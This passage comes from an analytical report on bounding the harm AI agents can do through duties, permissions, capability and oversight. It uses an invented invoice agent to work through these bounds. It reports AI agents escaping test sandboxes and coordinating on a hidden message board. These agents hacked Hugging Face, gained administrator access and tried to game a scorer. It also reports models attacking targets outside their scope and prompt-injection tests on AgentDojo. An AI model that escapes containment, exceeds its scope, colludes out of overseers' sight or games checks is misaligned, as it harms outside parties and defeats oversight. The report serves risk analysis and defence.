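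When a firm withdraws an agent's permissions, it also has to withdraw any that the agent passed on to others. If the finance director suspends the invoice agent but its helpers keep their logins, the work she meant to stop will continue. A firm can manage this while all the agents belong to it. Reid and colleagues warn that when a helper belongs to a supplier or a stranger, the firm that deployed the first agent can no longer reach the controls. Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol are common standards that let agents exchange tasks and use tools. Zhu and Cai conclude that these standards help systems work together but don't establish that a delegation deserves trust.

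### What tight permissions cost

A firm can remove access that an agent doesn't need without losing any useful work. For example, the invoice agent never needs to delete the ledger, so the firm can remove its ability to do so. Once the firm has removed all unnecessary access, any further restriction stops the agent from doing something useful.

Suppose the agent handles 400 invoices a month, of which 20 are above £5,000 and 120 are above £1,000. If the firm lowers the limit from £5,000 to £1,000, a clerk has to approve 120 payments a month instead of 20. At two minutes each, the approvals take four hours instead of 40 minutes. Some suppliers will wait longer for their money, and the firm may lose discounts for early payment.

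The extra approvals can also make the clerk worse at checking. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers were less likely to reject a dangerous one late in a session. If clerks tire similarly, the 100 smaller invoices will leave less attention for the 20 largest, and the lower limit could increase the firm's losses. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight may saturate faster than people can intervene. Foster treats oversight as a problem of allocating limited attention, which suggests saving approvals for payments that are unusually large, go to a new account or can't be reversed.

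People also find ways round restrictions that get in their way. A clerk who is tired of approving small payments may ask for the limit to go back up, or share her login with the agent. Sharing the login would be worse than a generous limit, because the agent would have all of her permissions and the records would show its actions as hers.

Shajari proposes widening an agent's permissions gradually, as an employer does with a new member of staff. An agent could begin in a simulation, move on to small, closely watched payments, and earn a higher limit as its record grows. The firm would have to collect the evidence itself, or at least not let the agent decide whether the evidence was sufficient. It should also be quicker to reduce the limit than to raise it. Success in a simulation would be limited evidence, because no real supplier can stop deliveries and no real money is spent. Shajari's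 experiments covered cutting and restoring an agent's authority, but not widening it gradually.

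## What harm can come from what an agent is able to do?

A firm can widen an agent's permissions gradually, but the agent has all of the model's skills from the start. The firm will never use most of these skills and may not know about all of them. The skills the firm doesn't use can cause harm only if the agent gets a chance to use them.

### Ability and opportunity

The KARO (knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities) framework, a logic for describing software agents, distinguishes an agent's abilities from its opportunities. *Formalising Abilities and Opportunities of Agents*, by van Linder, van der Hoek and Meyer, explains that an ability is internal to the agent, while an opportunity comes from the circumstances and is often just the absence of anything that would get in the way. For example, a caged lion is able to eat a zebra, but ideally it never has the opportunity.

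In the logic, A_i α means that agent i has the ability to do the action α. The expression ⟨do_i(α)⟩φ means that i has the opportunity to do α, and that φ will be true afterwards. An action is a practical possibility if the agent has both the ability and the opportunity (∧ means "and"):

PracPoss_i(α, φ) = A_i α ∧ ⟨do_i(α)⟩φ

An agent that doesn't know about a possibility is unlikely to act on it. The framework therefore has a stronger notion, in which K_i means "agent i knows that":

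Can_i(α, φ) = K_i PracPoss_i(α, φ)

For example, the invoice agent could pay the £7,000 invoice with a director's password from an old email. The payment is possible in practice from the first day, but the agent won't find the password until it opens the email, perhaps while looking for a missing receipt. Nobody has to change its model or permissions for this to happen.

KARO has no separate term for lent resources. A bank login is outside the agent, so in KARO it counts as part of opportunity, whereas Jung and colleagues count it as part of capability. *The Logic of Resources and Capabilities* (Bílková, Greco and colleagues, 2018) presents a later logic that treats resources alongside capabilities.

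An agent's ability is hard to judge when the agent never has the opportunity to use it. Van Linder and colleagues had to decide whether a caged lion is able to "eat a zebra, then fly to the moon". Under their optimistic rule it is, because they assume that an agent could do anything after a first step it has no opportunity to take. Under their pessimistic rule, the lion isn't even able to eat a zebra and then do nothing. They accept both odd results because the lion has no practical possibility of eating the zebra under either rule. That is reasonable for an agent planning its next move, but people deciding how strong the cage should be need to know what the lion could do if it got out.

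### How much of the ability is the model's own?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes the philosopher Vihvelin's distinction between narrow and wide abilities. Narrow abilities depend only on an agent's internal make-up, so exact duplicates have the same ones. Wide abilities also depend on the agent's surroundings. Intrinsic capability is narrow in this sense, so two copies of a model have the same intrinsic capability even if only one has a bank login.

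The idea is harder to apply to a model than to a person. A tennis player without a racquet still has a general ability to serve, and we know she needs a racquet to show it. A model stored on a disk does nothing until it has a prompt and a computer to run on. Its performance then varies with the wording of the prompt and the amount of computing, so no single score is its "real" ability. To use invented figures, one model might match 90% of invoices correctly if the firm pays for ten seconds of computing on each, 96% with a minute, and 98% with a minute and a search tool.

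One solution is to treat the whole pattern of results across set-ups as intrinsic to the model. The firm chooses how much computing to pay for and which tools to connect, but the model's training determines what it achieves with each combination. The firm needs the figure for its own set-up to decide whether to trust the agent with invoices. But to decide how strong its barriers should be, it needs the figure for the best set-up that anyone might give the agent, whether a fraudster who tries hundreds of prompts or the agent itself if it finds a way to get more computing.

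### What greater skill changes

If the supplier replaces the invoice agent's model with a more skilful one and the firm leaves the permissions unchanged, each permission lets the agent do more. The old model used its email account to send polite reminders. The new one can negotiate a discount, but a fraudster who redirects it can use it to send persuasive emails from a genuine company address.

The new model can also do things the old one couldn't. Perhaps the accounting software has a flaw that would let a skilled programmer change the payment limit. While the agent lacked that skill, the firm needed no barrier there, and it probably never noticed that it was relying on the agent's inability. The checks the firm did build may also fail to stop a better model.

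But the better model also misreads fewer amounts and spots more forgeries. Sienicki and Sienicki reject the simple rule that more capable AI is more dangerous, because the effects also depend on what people permit a system to do, who uses it and what safeguards are in place. The drop in ordinary mistakes is another reason to reject that rule.

Whether the firm gains overall depends on the numbers. Suppose the agent handles 4,800 invoices a year, and the old model made a mistake on 1% of them at an average cost of £200. Its mistakes cost £9,600 a year. If the new model makes mistakes on 0.25%, they cost £2,400, a saving of £7,200. But suppose the new model is also skilled enough to get round the bank's limits and empty the firm's £400,000 account. The saving and the new risk balance when the yearly probability *p* of that loss satisfies:

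p × £400,000 = £7,200

p = 1.8%

The break-even probability is 1.8%, and below it the new model lowers the firm's expected losses. If the bank's daily cap of £20,000 holds even against the new model, and a clerk checks the account every evening, the firm can lose at most £20,000 before someone notices, and the break-even probability rises to 36%.

Greater skill therefore reduces expected harm when ordinary mistakes cause most of the losses and the barriers don't depend on the agent's lack of skill. But the size of a single loss also matters. The firm can survive 48 small mistakes a year but might not survive losing £400,000 once, so it could reasonably refuse the new model even if *p* were only 1%.

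### Capability is not permission

Eide and Holt illustrate their distinction between capability and permission with a robot in a care home. A resident tells it, "Give me my insulin." The robot may be able to fetch the insulin, but Eide and Holt say it should decline, call a nurse and record the exchange, because giving medication is outside its role.

The ability to recognise that a request is out of bounds reduces harm. Eide and Holt argue that leading models lack this ability, citing Google DeepMind tests in which every major model violated physical safety constraints at least 30% of the time. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, and the constraints concerned matters such as how much force a particular robot may use, so the result is weak evidence about how a current model would respond to the request for insulin.

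Eide and Holt also want operators to provide stronger evidence the more autonomy they seek for a robot. Before a robot could deliver meals in a care home without constant supervision, for example, it would need at least 400 supervised hours at that site, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. Experience in a care home wouldn't count towards permission to work in a private household.

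This limit allows one intervention over exactly 400 hours. If interventions occur at random, a robot that needs an average of one per 100 hours, four times the permitted rate, still has about a 9% chance of meeting that condition. Eide and Holt acknowledge that they haven't validated their thresholds empirically.

### Counting what an agent can do

A second framework uses capability to decide how much scrutiny an agent needs. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) defines capabilities as the actions a system can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has. This definition is close to "performable actions" and much broader than intrinsic capability. Khoo and Foo work for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and designed the framework for organisations with many agents to assess.

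They classify agents by capability because many tools do the same job, and one tool may do several jobs. Their list of capabilities includes running code, managing files, sending official communications and "business transactions", which covers the invoice agent's payments.

For each capability, the organisation lists what could go wrong. The agent may fail by itself, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool may malfunction. The organisation then rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and applies controls to the risks that reach its thresholds. Khoo and colleagues work through two imaginary agents. A research assistant that searches the web has 38 applicable risks, of which ten need controls. A programming agent that builds and deploys web apps has 48, of which 25 need controls. The programming agent is riskier, but the gap between ten and 25 is partly due to its owner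 choosing a lower threshold for likelihood.

The method gives a firm a manageable way to start, and it rightly treats an agent that can move money differently from one that can only read. But it records which kinds of action an agent can perform, not how skilfully it performs them. If the supplier installs a much stronger model, the invoice agent's list of capabilities may stay the same, and the change will show up only if somebody revises the ratings.

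The framework also relies on developers to declare what their system can do. They can't declare an ability they don't know about, and a declaration of "no internet access" becomes wrong if the agent finds a way to get online.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity exercises in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI intended them to work independently and without general internet access.

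The agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help with the exercises. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI says the events didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

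METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unauthorised message board. Within four hours they developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym exercise, and they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

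The agents seem to have been trying to pass the test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI identified 198 exercises that none of its models had ever solved, and found that 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board were among them. As with the £7,000 invoice, the agents had a task and often no known permitted way to complete it.

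Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating. They continued because they had read that the scorer would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

KARO treats an opportunity as something external, but these agents created opportunities for themselves. The logic can express this with a rule for doing one action, α₁, and then another, α₂:

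⟨do_i(α₁; α₂)⟩φ ↔ ⟨do_i(α₁)⟩⟨do_i(α₂)⟩φ

An agent has the opportunity to take two steps in sequence if it can take the first and doing so gives it the opportunity to take the second. Someone who checks only whether a sandboxed agent has internet access now will miss a sequence of steps that would give it access later. OpenAI had tested its sandbox beforehand, but the agents combined several flaws that nobody had known about.

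The number of agents mattered too. OpenAI says the agents pooled their work and computing power by sharing messages, and achieved far more than one might have alone. Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If 1,200 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%, and that agent can then tell the others. A single agent tested alone would almost certainly not find a way out.

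Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations without authorisation during cybersecurity tests, in incidents dating back to April. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, so the breaches seem to have been possible at least partly because of human error. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to get past a barrier that OpenAI believed was sound.

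Much of the public evidence about the Hugging Face incident comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. But agents had been leaving messages for one another since May, and gained administrator access to the OpenAI cluster on 19 July.

### Ability or disposition

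KARO describes what an agent can do but not its motives, so it can't be used to determine whether the agent will do it. That also depends on the agent's disposition, which is its tendency to attempt an action when it has the chance. The Hugging Face incident required both ability and disposition, and CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

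The agents' conduct probably varied more than their ability. Some found the message board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't cover them. Another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, and it did, although the message gave it no new skill.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym exercises. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. This suggests disposition depends heavily on the set-up, although the different software may also have changed what the model could do. A model's good behaviour in a product is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

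In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on its test of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network. OpenAI's cyber classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) were switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assigned scope. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%.

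A completed attack requires an attempt and then success:

P(completed) = P(attempted) × P(succeeded, if attempted)

Neither rate can be lower than their product, so Astra attempted the attack in at least 29.2% of runs and succeeded in at least 29.2% of its attempts. The result therefore shows both ability and disposition under those conditions, but not which of them explains the difference between the two models. Astra might have attempted the attack about as often as Sol and succeeded more often, or attempted it more often with similar skill.

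Testers could separate skill from inclination to exceed scope by counting both failed attempts and completed attacks. They could also instruct each model to carry out the attack in a closed simulation, to measure its ability when it is trying. If Astra is mainly more skilful, its users need stronger barriers. If it is mainly more inclined to exceed its scope, further training might help, though the barriers would still matter while the training remained imperfect.

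A record of what an agent did also can't show what else it would have done. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether an agent would have been willing to behave even worse in other circumstances.

### Why measured capability is a lower bound

An agent that completes a task fairly in a test is able to do it under those conditions, but a failure proves much less. On one traditional account discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, having an ability means that you would do the thing if you tried. A failed test therefore counts against an agent's ability only if the agent really tried. Even then, a better prompt, another tool or more computing power might have let it succeed.

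*Tracking and managing deemed abilities* (2021) presents a logic for inferring what an agent is able to do from a record of successes and failures. The user decides what counts as evidence for or against an ability, and that decision matters a great deal for an AI agent. For example, the 198 unsolved ExploitGym exercises might be beyond the models' skill, but OpenAI says that some exercises may have no known solution.

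How reliably an agent must succeed at a task to count as able to do it depends on the purpose of the assessment. In KARO, an agent with an ability succeeds every time it has the opportunity. A firm would want that standard for paying invoices. It should use a much lower standard for forbidden actions, because an agent that gets round the payment limit once in 50 attempts is dangerous if it can try 50 times.

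Scores can also be too high. An ExploitGym agent that copied the answer would have received credit for exploiting a flaw it never found, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the answer. The score would overstate the agent's skill at the exercise and would not measure its ability to leave the sandbox. Measured capability is a lower bound only when the successes are genuine, and only for the abilities the test covers.

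Some tests have become too easy to show the upper limit of what agents can do. METR measures an agent's time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It also described its June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

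A firm can't tell from "at least 16 hours" whether the agent could complete a project that would take a person three days or three weeks. A 50% success rate also doesn't mean that the agent is dependable at tasks of that length. A firm that uses such a figure to choose its barriers needs to leave a margin for skill that the test couldn't measure.

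## How do the three together determine the worst an agent can do?

An agent's responsibility, authorisation and capability limit harm in different ways, so a firm has to consider all three together to work out the worst its agent could do. The simple model below illustrates this for the invoice agent with invented figures, though parts of it resemble published models.

### The actions an agent can reach

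Let C be the set of actions the agent could perform if nobody blocked them, and P the set of actions it is permitted to take. B is the set of forbidden actions that something other than the agent actually blocks. Jung and colleagues would drop a blocked action from the performable set, but C keeps it here so that the effect of the barriers stays visible. An agent that stops respecting its permissions can reach:

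reachable = C − B

If the firm blocks every forbidden action, the agent can take only the actions in C ∩ P, which it is both able and permitted to perform. If the firm blocks nothing, the agent can take any action in C. Most firms block some forbidden actions but not all. In the table of ten actions, the agent can perform eight, three of which are forbidden. If the bank blocks only payments above the limit, a misbehaving agent can still take seven. A permission that nobody enforces has no effect on the worst case, although it still guides an agent that obeys.

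*Formalizing Agents, Power, and Authority*, an online framework for delegating work to AI, defines authority as what an agent both can and may do (C ∩ P), which describes what a misbehaving agent can do only if enforcement is perfect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines an agent's blast radius as the resources and effects that one mistake can reach before the agent needs a new authorisation decision, which is closer to C − B. In one of its cases, an agent that deleted a production system was then able to delete the backup because both accepted the same credential.

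Some researchers instead count all the resources that a person or program can reach in a graph of permissions, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of mismatches between trust and authorisation in agents. Such a graph leaves out skill, so a model upgrade wouldn't change it.

Harm by omission needs a separate term. Let R be the agent's assigned duties. Only the duties in R that nobody else would carry out add to the worst case:

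worst harm = worst harm from reachable actions before someone steps in + harm from neglecting uncovered duties

### The worst case in pounds

Suppose the bank accepts at most 40 payments a day from the agent's login. A clerk checks the payments every evening and stops the agent if she finds a bad one. The account holds £3 million, and the firm can't recover money once it has left. Counting payments only, the worst loss is:

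worst loss = payments per day × days between checks × largest payment

The largest payment is the most the agent is able to pay or the limit the bank enforces, whichever is smaller. The firm's current model is able to pay £50,000 at a time.

| Set-up | Largest payment | Days between checks | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank enforces the £5,000 limit | £5,000 | 1 | £200,000 |
| The limit is only an instruction | £50,000 | 1 | £2,000,000 |
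| The limit is only an instruction, but an older model can't make larger payments | £5,000 | 1 | £200,000 |
| The bank enforces the limit, but the clerk checks every five working days | £5,000 | 5 | £1,000,000 |

The older model couldn't complete an extra form the bank requires for payments above £5,000. While the firm used that model, the written limit seemed to work, since no larger payment went out. When the supplier replaced the model, the worst possible loss rose tenfold, although the firm hadn't changed the agent's duties, its permissions or the clerk's routine. The old model's lack of skill had given the same protection as a limit at the bank, but a limit at the bank would still have applied after the upgrade.

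Suppose a missed tax return would cost the firm another £30,000, and nobody else would notice it. With an enforced limit and daily checks, the agent's worst case is £230,000. If the firm gives the return back to its accountant, the agent's worst case falls to £200,000, but the firm still loses the £30,000 if the accountant doesn't file the return.

### Which limit binds

A limit is binding if changing it slightly would change the worst loss. The £5,000 limit is binding when the bank enforces it. Switching to a weaker model that can pay only £20,000 at a time would not change the worst loss, because the bank already refuses payments above £5,000.

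When the limit is only an instruction, the agent's ability determines the worst it can do. The finance director could rewrite the instruction to say £1,000, and the worst loss would still be £2,000,000.

The number of payments and the time between checks multiply the largest payment, so they matter in every row of the table. Halving the number of payments halves the loss whether skill or the bank sets the largest payment. Resources can also limit the loss. If the account held only £400,000, the agent could lose no more than that, and the worst-case loss would be the same with checks every five days as with no enforced limit. The firm could deliberately limit its losses this way by keeping most of its money in an account the agent can't reach.

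The payment limit has no effect on the tax return. If the bank enforced a limit of £500, the worst loss from a day's payments would fall to £20,000, which is less than the £30,000 for the missed return. The firm would then probably gain more by asking the bookkeeper to check the return than by lowering the limit again.

A limit that isn't binding may still be worth having in case the binding one fails. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends nested limits of this kind, from a sandbox around the agent's process to restrictions on files, network access, request rates and spending.

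### Sequences of actions

C and B describe a single moment, but an action can change both. If the bank lets the agent's login edit the payment limit, the agent could raise it to £50,000 and then make its 40 payments. The worst loss would be £2,000,000, even though the bank was enforcing the £5,000 limit before the change. The firm therefore has to count everything the agent could reach through any series of steps.

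This can be very hard to work out. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, credits Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman with showing how hard it generally is to decide whether someone can acquire a right through a series of permitted changes, unless the system restricts those changes. The firm can deal with this in practice by restricting them. If the agent can't edit limits or permissions, it can't remove a barrier with one action and then do what the barrier had prevented.

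One way to stop a harmful combination of actions is to block outgoing mail once an agent has opened the payroll. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) generalises this by having software outside the model check each request against what the agent has already done in the same session.

Muruaga tested the worst case by inserting the attacker's action into the agent's run after its first legitimate tool call, rather than waiting for a model to fall for an attack. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to redirect agents, controls cut the success rate for data theft from 75–100% to zero in all four areas tested. A check on whether each action fitted the declared task gave less complete protection, cutting destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. The controls also interfered with legitimate work, lowering the agents' utility scores by 8.6 percentage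 points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

Muruaga proves that no prohibited combination can get through, but only if somebody has listed every dangerous combination. He also assumes an attacker can't operate across sessions. An agent with memory might read the payroll on Monday and email the figures on Tuesday, so the firm would have to keep the history for longer than one session.

### Several agents

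Suppose the firm adds an ordering agent that can create purchase orders but can't pay anyone. The invoice agent pays only invoices that match an order. Neither agent alone can pay for goods that nobody at the firm wanted, but together they can, because the ordering agent can create a false order and the invoice agent can pay the matching invoice.

Skills combine as well as permissions. Suppose the invoice agent still runs on the older model, which has the bank login but can't complete the form for large payments. A research agent with a stronger model has no login but can explain the form. If the limit is only an instruction, the pair can pay £50,000 at a time, which neither could do alone. So the actions that two agents can reach together may exceed the two separate sets combined:

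reachable(1 and 2 together) ⊇ reachable(1) ∪ reachable(2)

Reid and colleagues warn that the same effect can occur on a larger scale, when a population of agents acquires collective capabilities that no single agent has and no principal authorised.

Parisel offers a way to screen for dangerous combinations before a firm deploys its agents. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes its own actions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. One agent counts as influencing another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Their actions must also span parts of the organisation that are far enough apart or sensitive enough to exceed a threshold. In Parisel's example, one agent seeks access to a restricted release, and another decides whether to grant it after reading evidence that the first agent wrote.

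Parisel's method is deliberately cautious. It treats influence over an agent as access to all of that agent's actions, so it will flag some harmless arrangements. It could also miss a real danger, because it only combines actions that people have already assigned to agents. If neither agent's list included payments of £50,000, the combined list wouldn't include them either.

More agents also mean more payments. Five invoice agents with separate logins, each making 40 payments of £5,000, could lose £1,000,000 in a day. All five would be unlikely to fail at once if they failed independently, but agents that share a model may all accept the same forged invoice.

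*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) simulates losses across a fleet of 256 agents. If the agents are independent, $153 per agent would cover the recoverable financial losses in 99% of cases. If they share a model, it would take $782 per agent, so running more agents on one model spreads the risk much less than it appears to. Nagaraj and Lee are Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, and they stress that their figures are illustrative.

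### What the model leaves out

The example counts only payments. The model can include other harm, such as a leaked payroll, only if someone puts a value on it. The model also assumes that the firm knows C, although tests give at best a lower bound on an agent's skill.

Responsibility, authorisation and capability can't determine the worst loss by themselves, because it also depends on oversight. In the table, less frequent checks raised the loss fivefold while all three stayed the same. The model therefore includes oversight separately, as the number of days between checks. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for scoring agent risk, instead treats oversight as part of autonomy. Its scale runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions, and daily review of the logs scores 3. The number of days is more useful for estimating losses, because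 the loss grows with each day between checks.

The time between checks is an optimistic measure because the clerk may not always notice the bad payments. If she misses them on one evening in five, 20% of failures will continue into a second day and could cost £400,000 or more.

The worst case deliberately leaves out disposition. It is based on the same assumption used in Muruaga's tests, that the agent attempts the most harmful thing it can reach. This assumption is sensible for choosing barriers, but it gives a careful model and a reckless one the same score, so it can't help the firm choose between them.

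*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) separates intrinsic factors from extrinsic ones. The intrinsic factors are a system's capabilities and propensities, which include disposition. The extrinsic factors are its deployment context, its permissions and its affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities available to it. The playbook advises policymakers to concentrate on the extrinsic factors for now. Researchers don't agree on which capabilities and propensities could lead to a loss of control, at what level they become dangerous, or how several of them would combine.

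This advice also suits a firm, but looking only at extrinsic factors would have missed the danger of the upgrade, because the agent's workplace, login and permissions stayed the same. Stix and colleagues recommend a new assessment whenever the risk profile changes, but the firm has to realise that a new model changes it.

### When one part changes another

C, P, B and R are separate sets in the model, but in practice they affect one another. An agent given a new duty also gets new permissions, a new login lets it perform more actions, and a good record makes the firm more likely to raise the limit. Stix and colleagues add that advanced systems might one day manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions.

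The calculation works even if the three sets depend on each other, because they only describe the situation at one time. But after changing one set, the firm has to include any resulting changes to the others. Suppose it makes the agent responsible for staff expenses and gives it a login for the expenses system, which allows another 20 payments a day of up to £1,000. With an enforced £5,000 limit at the bank, the worst loss in a day rises from £200,000 to £220,000. The new duty has increased the possible harm by commission as well as by omission, because it came with a login.

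### Adding probability

A worst-case figure doesn't show how likely the loss is. Suppose one set-up has a one in 10,000 chance each year of losing £2,000,000, and another has a one in 20 chance of losing £200,000. The expected losses are £200 and £10,000 a year. A firm that looked only at the worst case would choose the set-up with 50 times the expected loss. That might still be the right choice if losing £2,000,000 would bankrupt the firm.

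Nagaraj and Lee estimate expected harm by adapting a formula that banks use for loans:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The probability of at least one harmful action depends on how many steps the agent takes before anyone reviews them. If each step has a probability *h* of being harmful, the probability over *T* steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. If each payment the invoice agent makes has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the probability is about 0.4% for a day's 40 payments and 2.0% for the 200 payments between five-day checks. When *h* is small, Nagaraj and Lee's formula gives a probability that grows slightly more slowly than the number of steps, although they write that it grows faster.

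Severity falls if the firm can detect the harm in time and undo it. If the firm has an 80% chance of detecting the harm in time and then a 50% chance of recovering the money, it would get back 40% on average. Blast radius covers everything an action can reach, including permissions that the agent doesn't normally use but an attacker might activate.

Multiplying the averages of the three factors gives the correct expected loss only if the factors are independent. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer sessions in which an attack simultaneously made harmful actions more likely, made recovery less likely and enlarged the blast radius. Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true average was $1,775. Attacks occurred in only 3% of sessions but accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. The size of the gap depends on invented parameters, but its cause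 is realistic, since a fraudster may well send a forged invoice on a Friday evening, when nobody will check it until Monday.

The firm can check its own settings more easily than it can estimate these probabilities. It could therefore use the worst case to identify losses it couldn't survive, block the actions that lead to them, and use rough probabilities for everything else.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing can substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. They are partly right, because a cash reserve can't recall leaked data. But they also assume that review can't intercept an irreversible action, although a clerk who approves each payment before it is sent can intercept one.

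### Scores instead of pounds

Many published models give each factor a score. *Formalizing Agents, Power, and Authority* multiplies an agent's power, its agency (how coherently it pursues a goal) and its misalignment. Scoring responsibility, authorisation and capability from 1 to 5 and multiplying them in the same way would be misleading.

If the three scores are multiplied, lowering one can lower the total without reducing the worst loss. Suppose the invoice agent scores 3 for responsibility, 2 for authorisation and 5 for capability, which gives 30. With a weaker model that scores 4 for capability, the total falls to 24, so the agent looks 20% safer. But if the bank enforces the £5,000 limit and both models can pay that much, the worst loss is £200,000 either way. An agent with no duties might score zero for responsibility, and so zero overall, even if its login lets it empty the account.

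Scores of this kind are also only ranks, so a 3 needn't mean three times as much as a 1. An agent that scores 1 and 3 on two factors has a product of 3, and one that scores 2 and 2 has a product of 4. If the firm had numbered the same levels 1, 2 and 5, the products would be 5 and 4, and the first agent would rank higher.

Averages have a different weakness, because they can hide a severe risk among milder ones. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) scores autonomy, reversibility, blast radius and how fast a system's policy can change, each from 1 to 3. Each institution chooses its own weights, and a weighted average of 2.5 or more would trigger mandatory controls. Suppose the weights are equal and a high reversibility score means that harm is hard to undo. An agent that scores 3 for reversibility and blast radius but 1 for the other two averages 2.0, so it would not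 trigger the mandatory controls, even though it could do widespread harm that is hard to undo.

*MI9* (2025) averages twelve scores for an agent's autonomy, adaptability and continuity (which includes how much it remembers between sessions). The index is meant to reflect the agent's inherent capabilities, so it probably wouldn't change if the bank began to enforce the payment limit. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) also averages up to twelve scores, but it considers the highest single score when assigning the final risk level. *AURA* (2025) adds a measure of how unevenly risk is spread, to reveal agents with a low average but one or two dominant risks. Both ARC and AURA improve on a plain average, but neither can show which limit is binding.

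Measuring the factors instead of scoring them is also difficult. Engin and Hand propose tracking an agent's decision authority, process autonomy and accountability, and adding controls when it crosses certain thresholds. Khoo and colleagues doubt that organisations can measure these factors accurately or set the thresholds well.

The calculation in pounds avoids some of these problems because its factors have units. Payments per day, days and pounds per payment multiply to give pounds. But the figure of £200,000 is right only if the bank refuses the forty-first payment of the day. If 40 is just the number of payments the agent usually makes, and the bank would accept 4,000, the agent could lose the whole £3 million before the clerk's evening check.

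## Do other definitions and scales of autonomy serve safety better?

To work out the worst an agent can do, a firm needs to know the agent's duties, permissions, skill and oversight. Most other accounts of autonomy cover fewer of these factors, and they differ on what matters. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) puts a driverless Waymo car on the second-highest of its six levels of autonomy, because the car drives without human control and asks for help only in unusual cases. But *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* doesn't count a self-driving car as autonomous if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

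Each use of "autonomy" is internally consistent, but a definition is useful for safety only if it distinguishes between agents that could do different amounts of harm.

### The main rivals

The most familiar definition treats autonomy as freedom from intervention. In 1995 Wooldridge and Jennings described autonomous agents as operating without direct intervention from people or other systems, and having some control over their own actions. By this standard, the invoice agent becomes more autonomous if the clerk checks its payments weekly instead of daily. In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe describe a common version that measures autonomy by how far an agent can achieve its goals without intervention, so an agent that depends heavily on others has little autonomy.

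A second approach, which Luck and colleagues attribute to Barber and Martin (1999), measures an agent's autonomy by its share in making each decision. An agent that decides alone has complete autonomy over that decision. If it shares the decision, its autonomy falls as more participants join, and if it has no say, it is "command-driven" and has none. The invoice agent might decide alone when to pay a £400 stationery bill but have no say in which bank the firm uses. This approach allows an agent's autonomy to vary between decisions, but it leaves out the stakes, even though a half share in a decision about £3 million matters more than full control over the stationery bill.

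Castelfranchi and Falcone treat autonomy as a relation, in which an agent is autonomous only from a particular party and for a particular task. The invoice agent may be independent of the clerk when it pays suppliers but rely on her for the figures in the tax return. Jung and colleagues drew on this work for their model, which covers both what an agent is allowed to do and what it can do without help.

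Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, ask where an agent's goals come from. They define three kinds of thing, each a special case of the one before (∅ is the empty set):

object = a set of actions and a set of attributes

agent = an object with goals ≠ ∅

autonomous agent = an agent with motivations ≠ ∅

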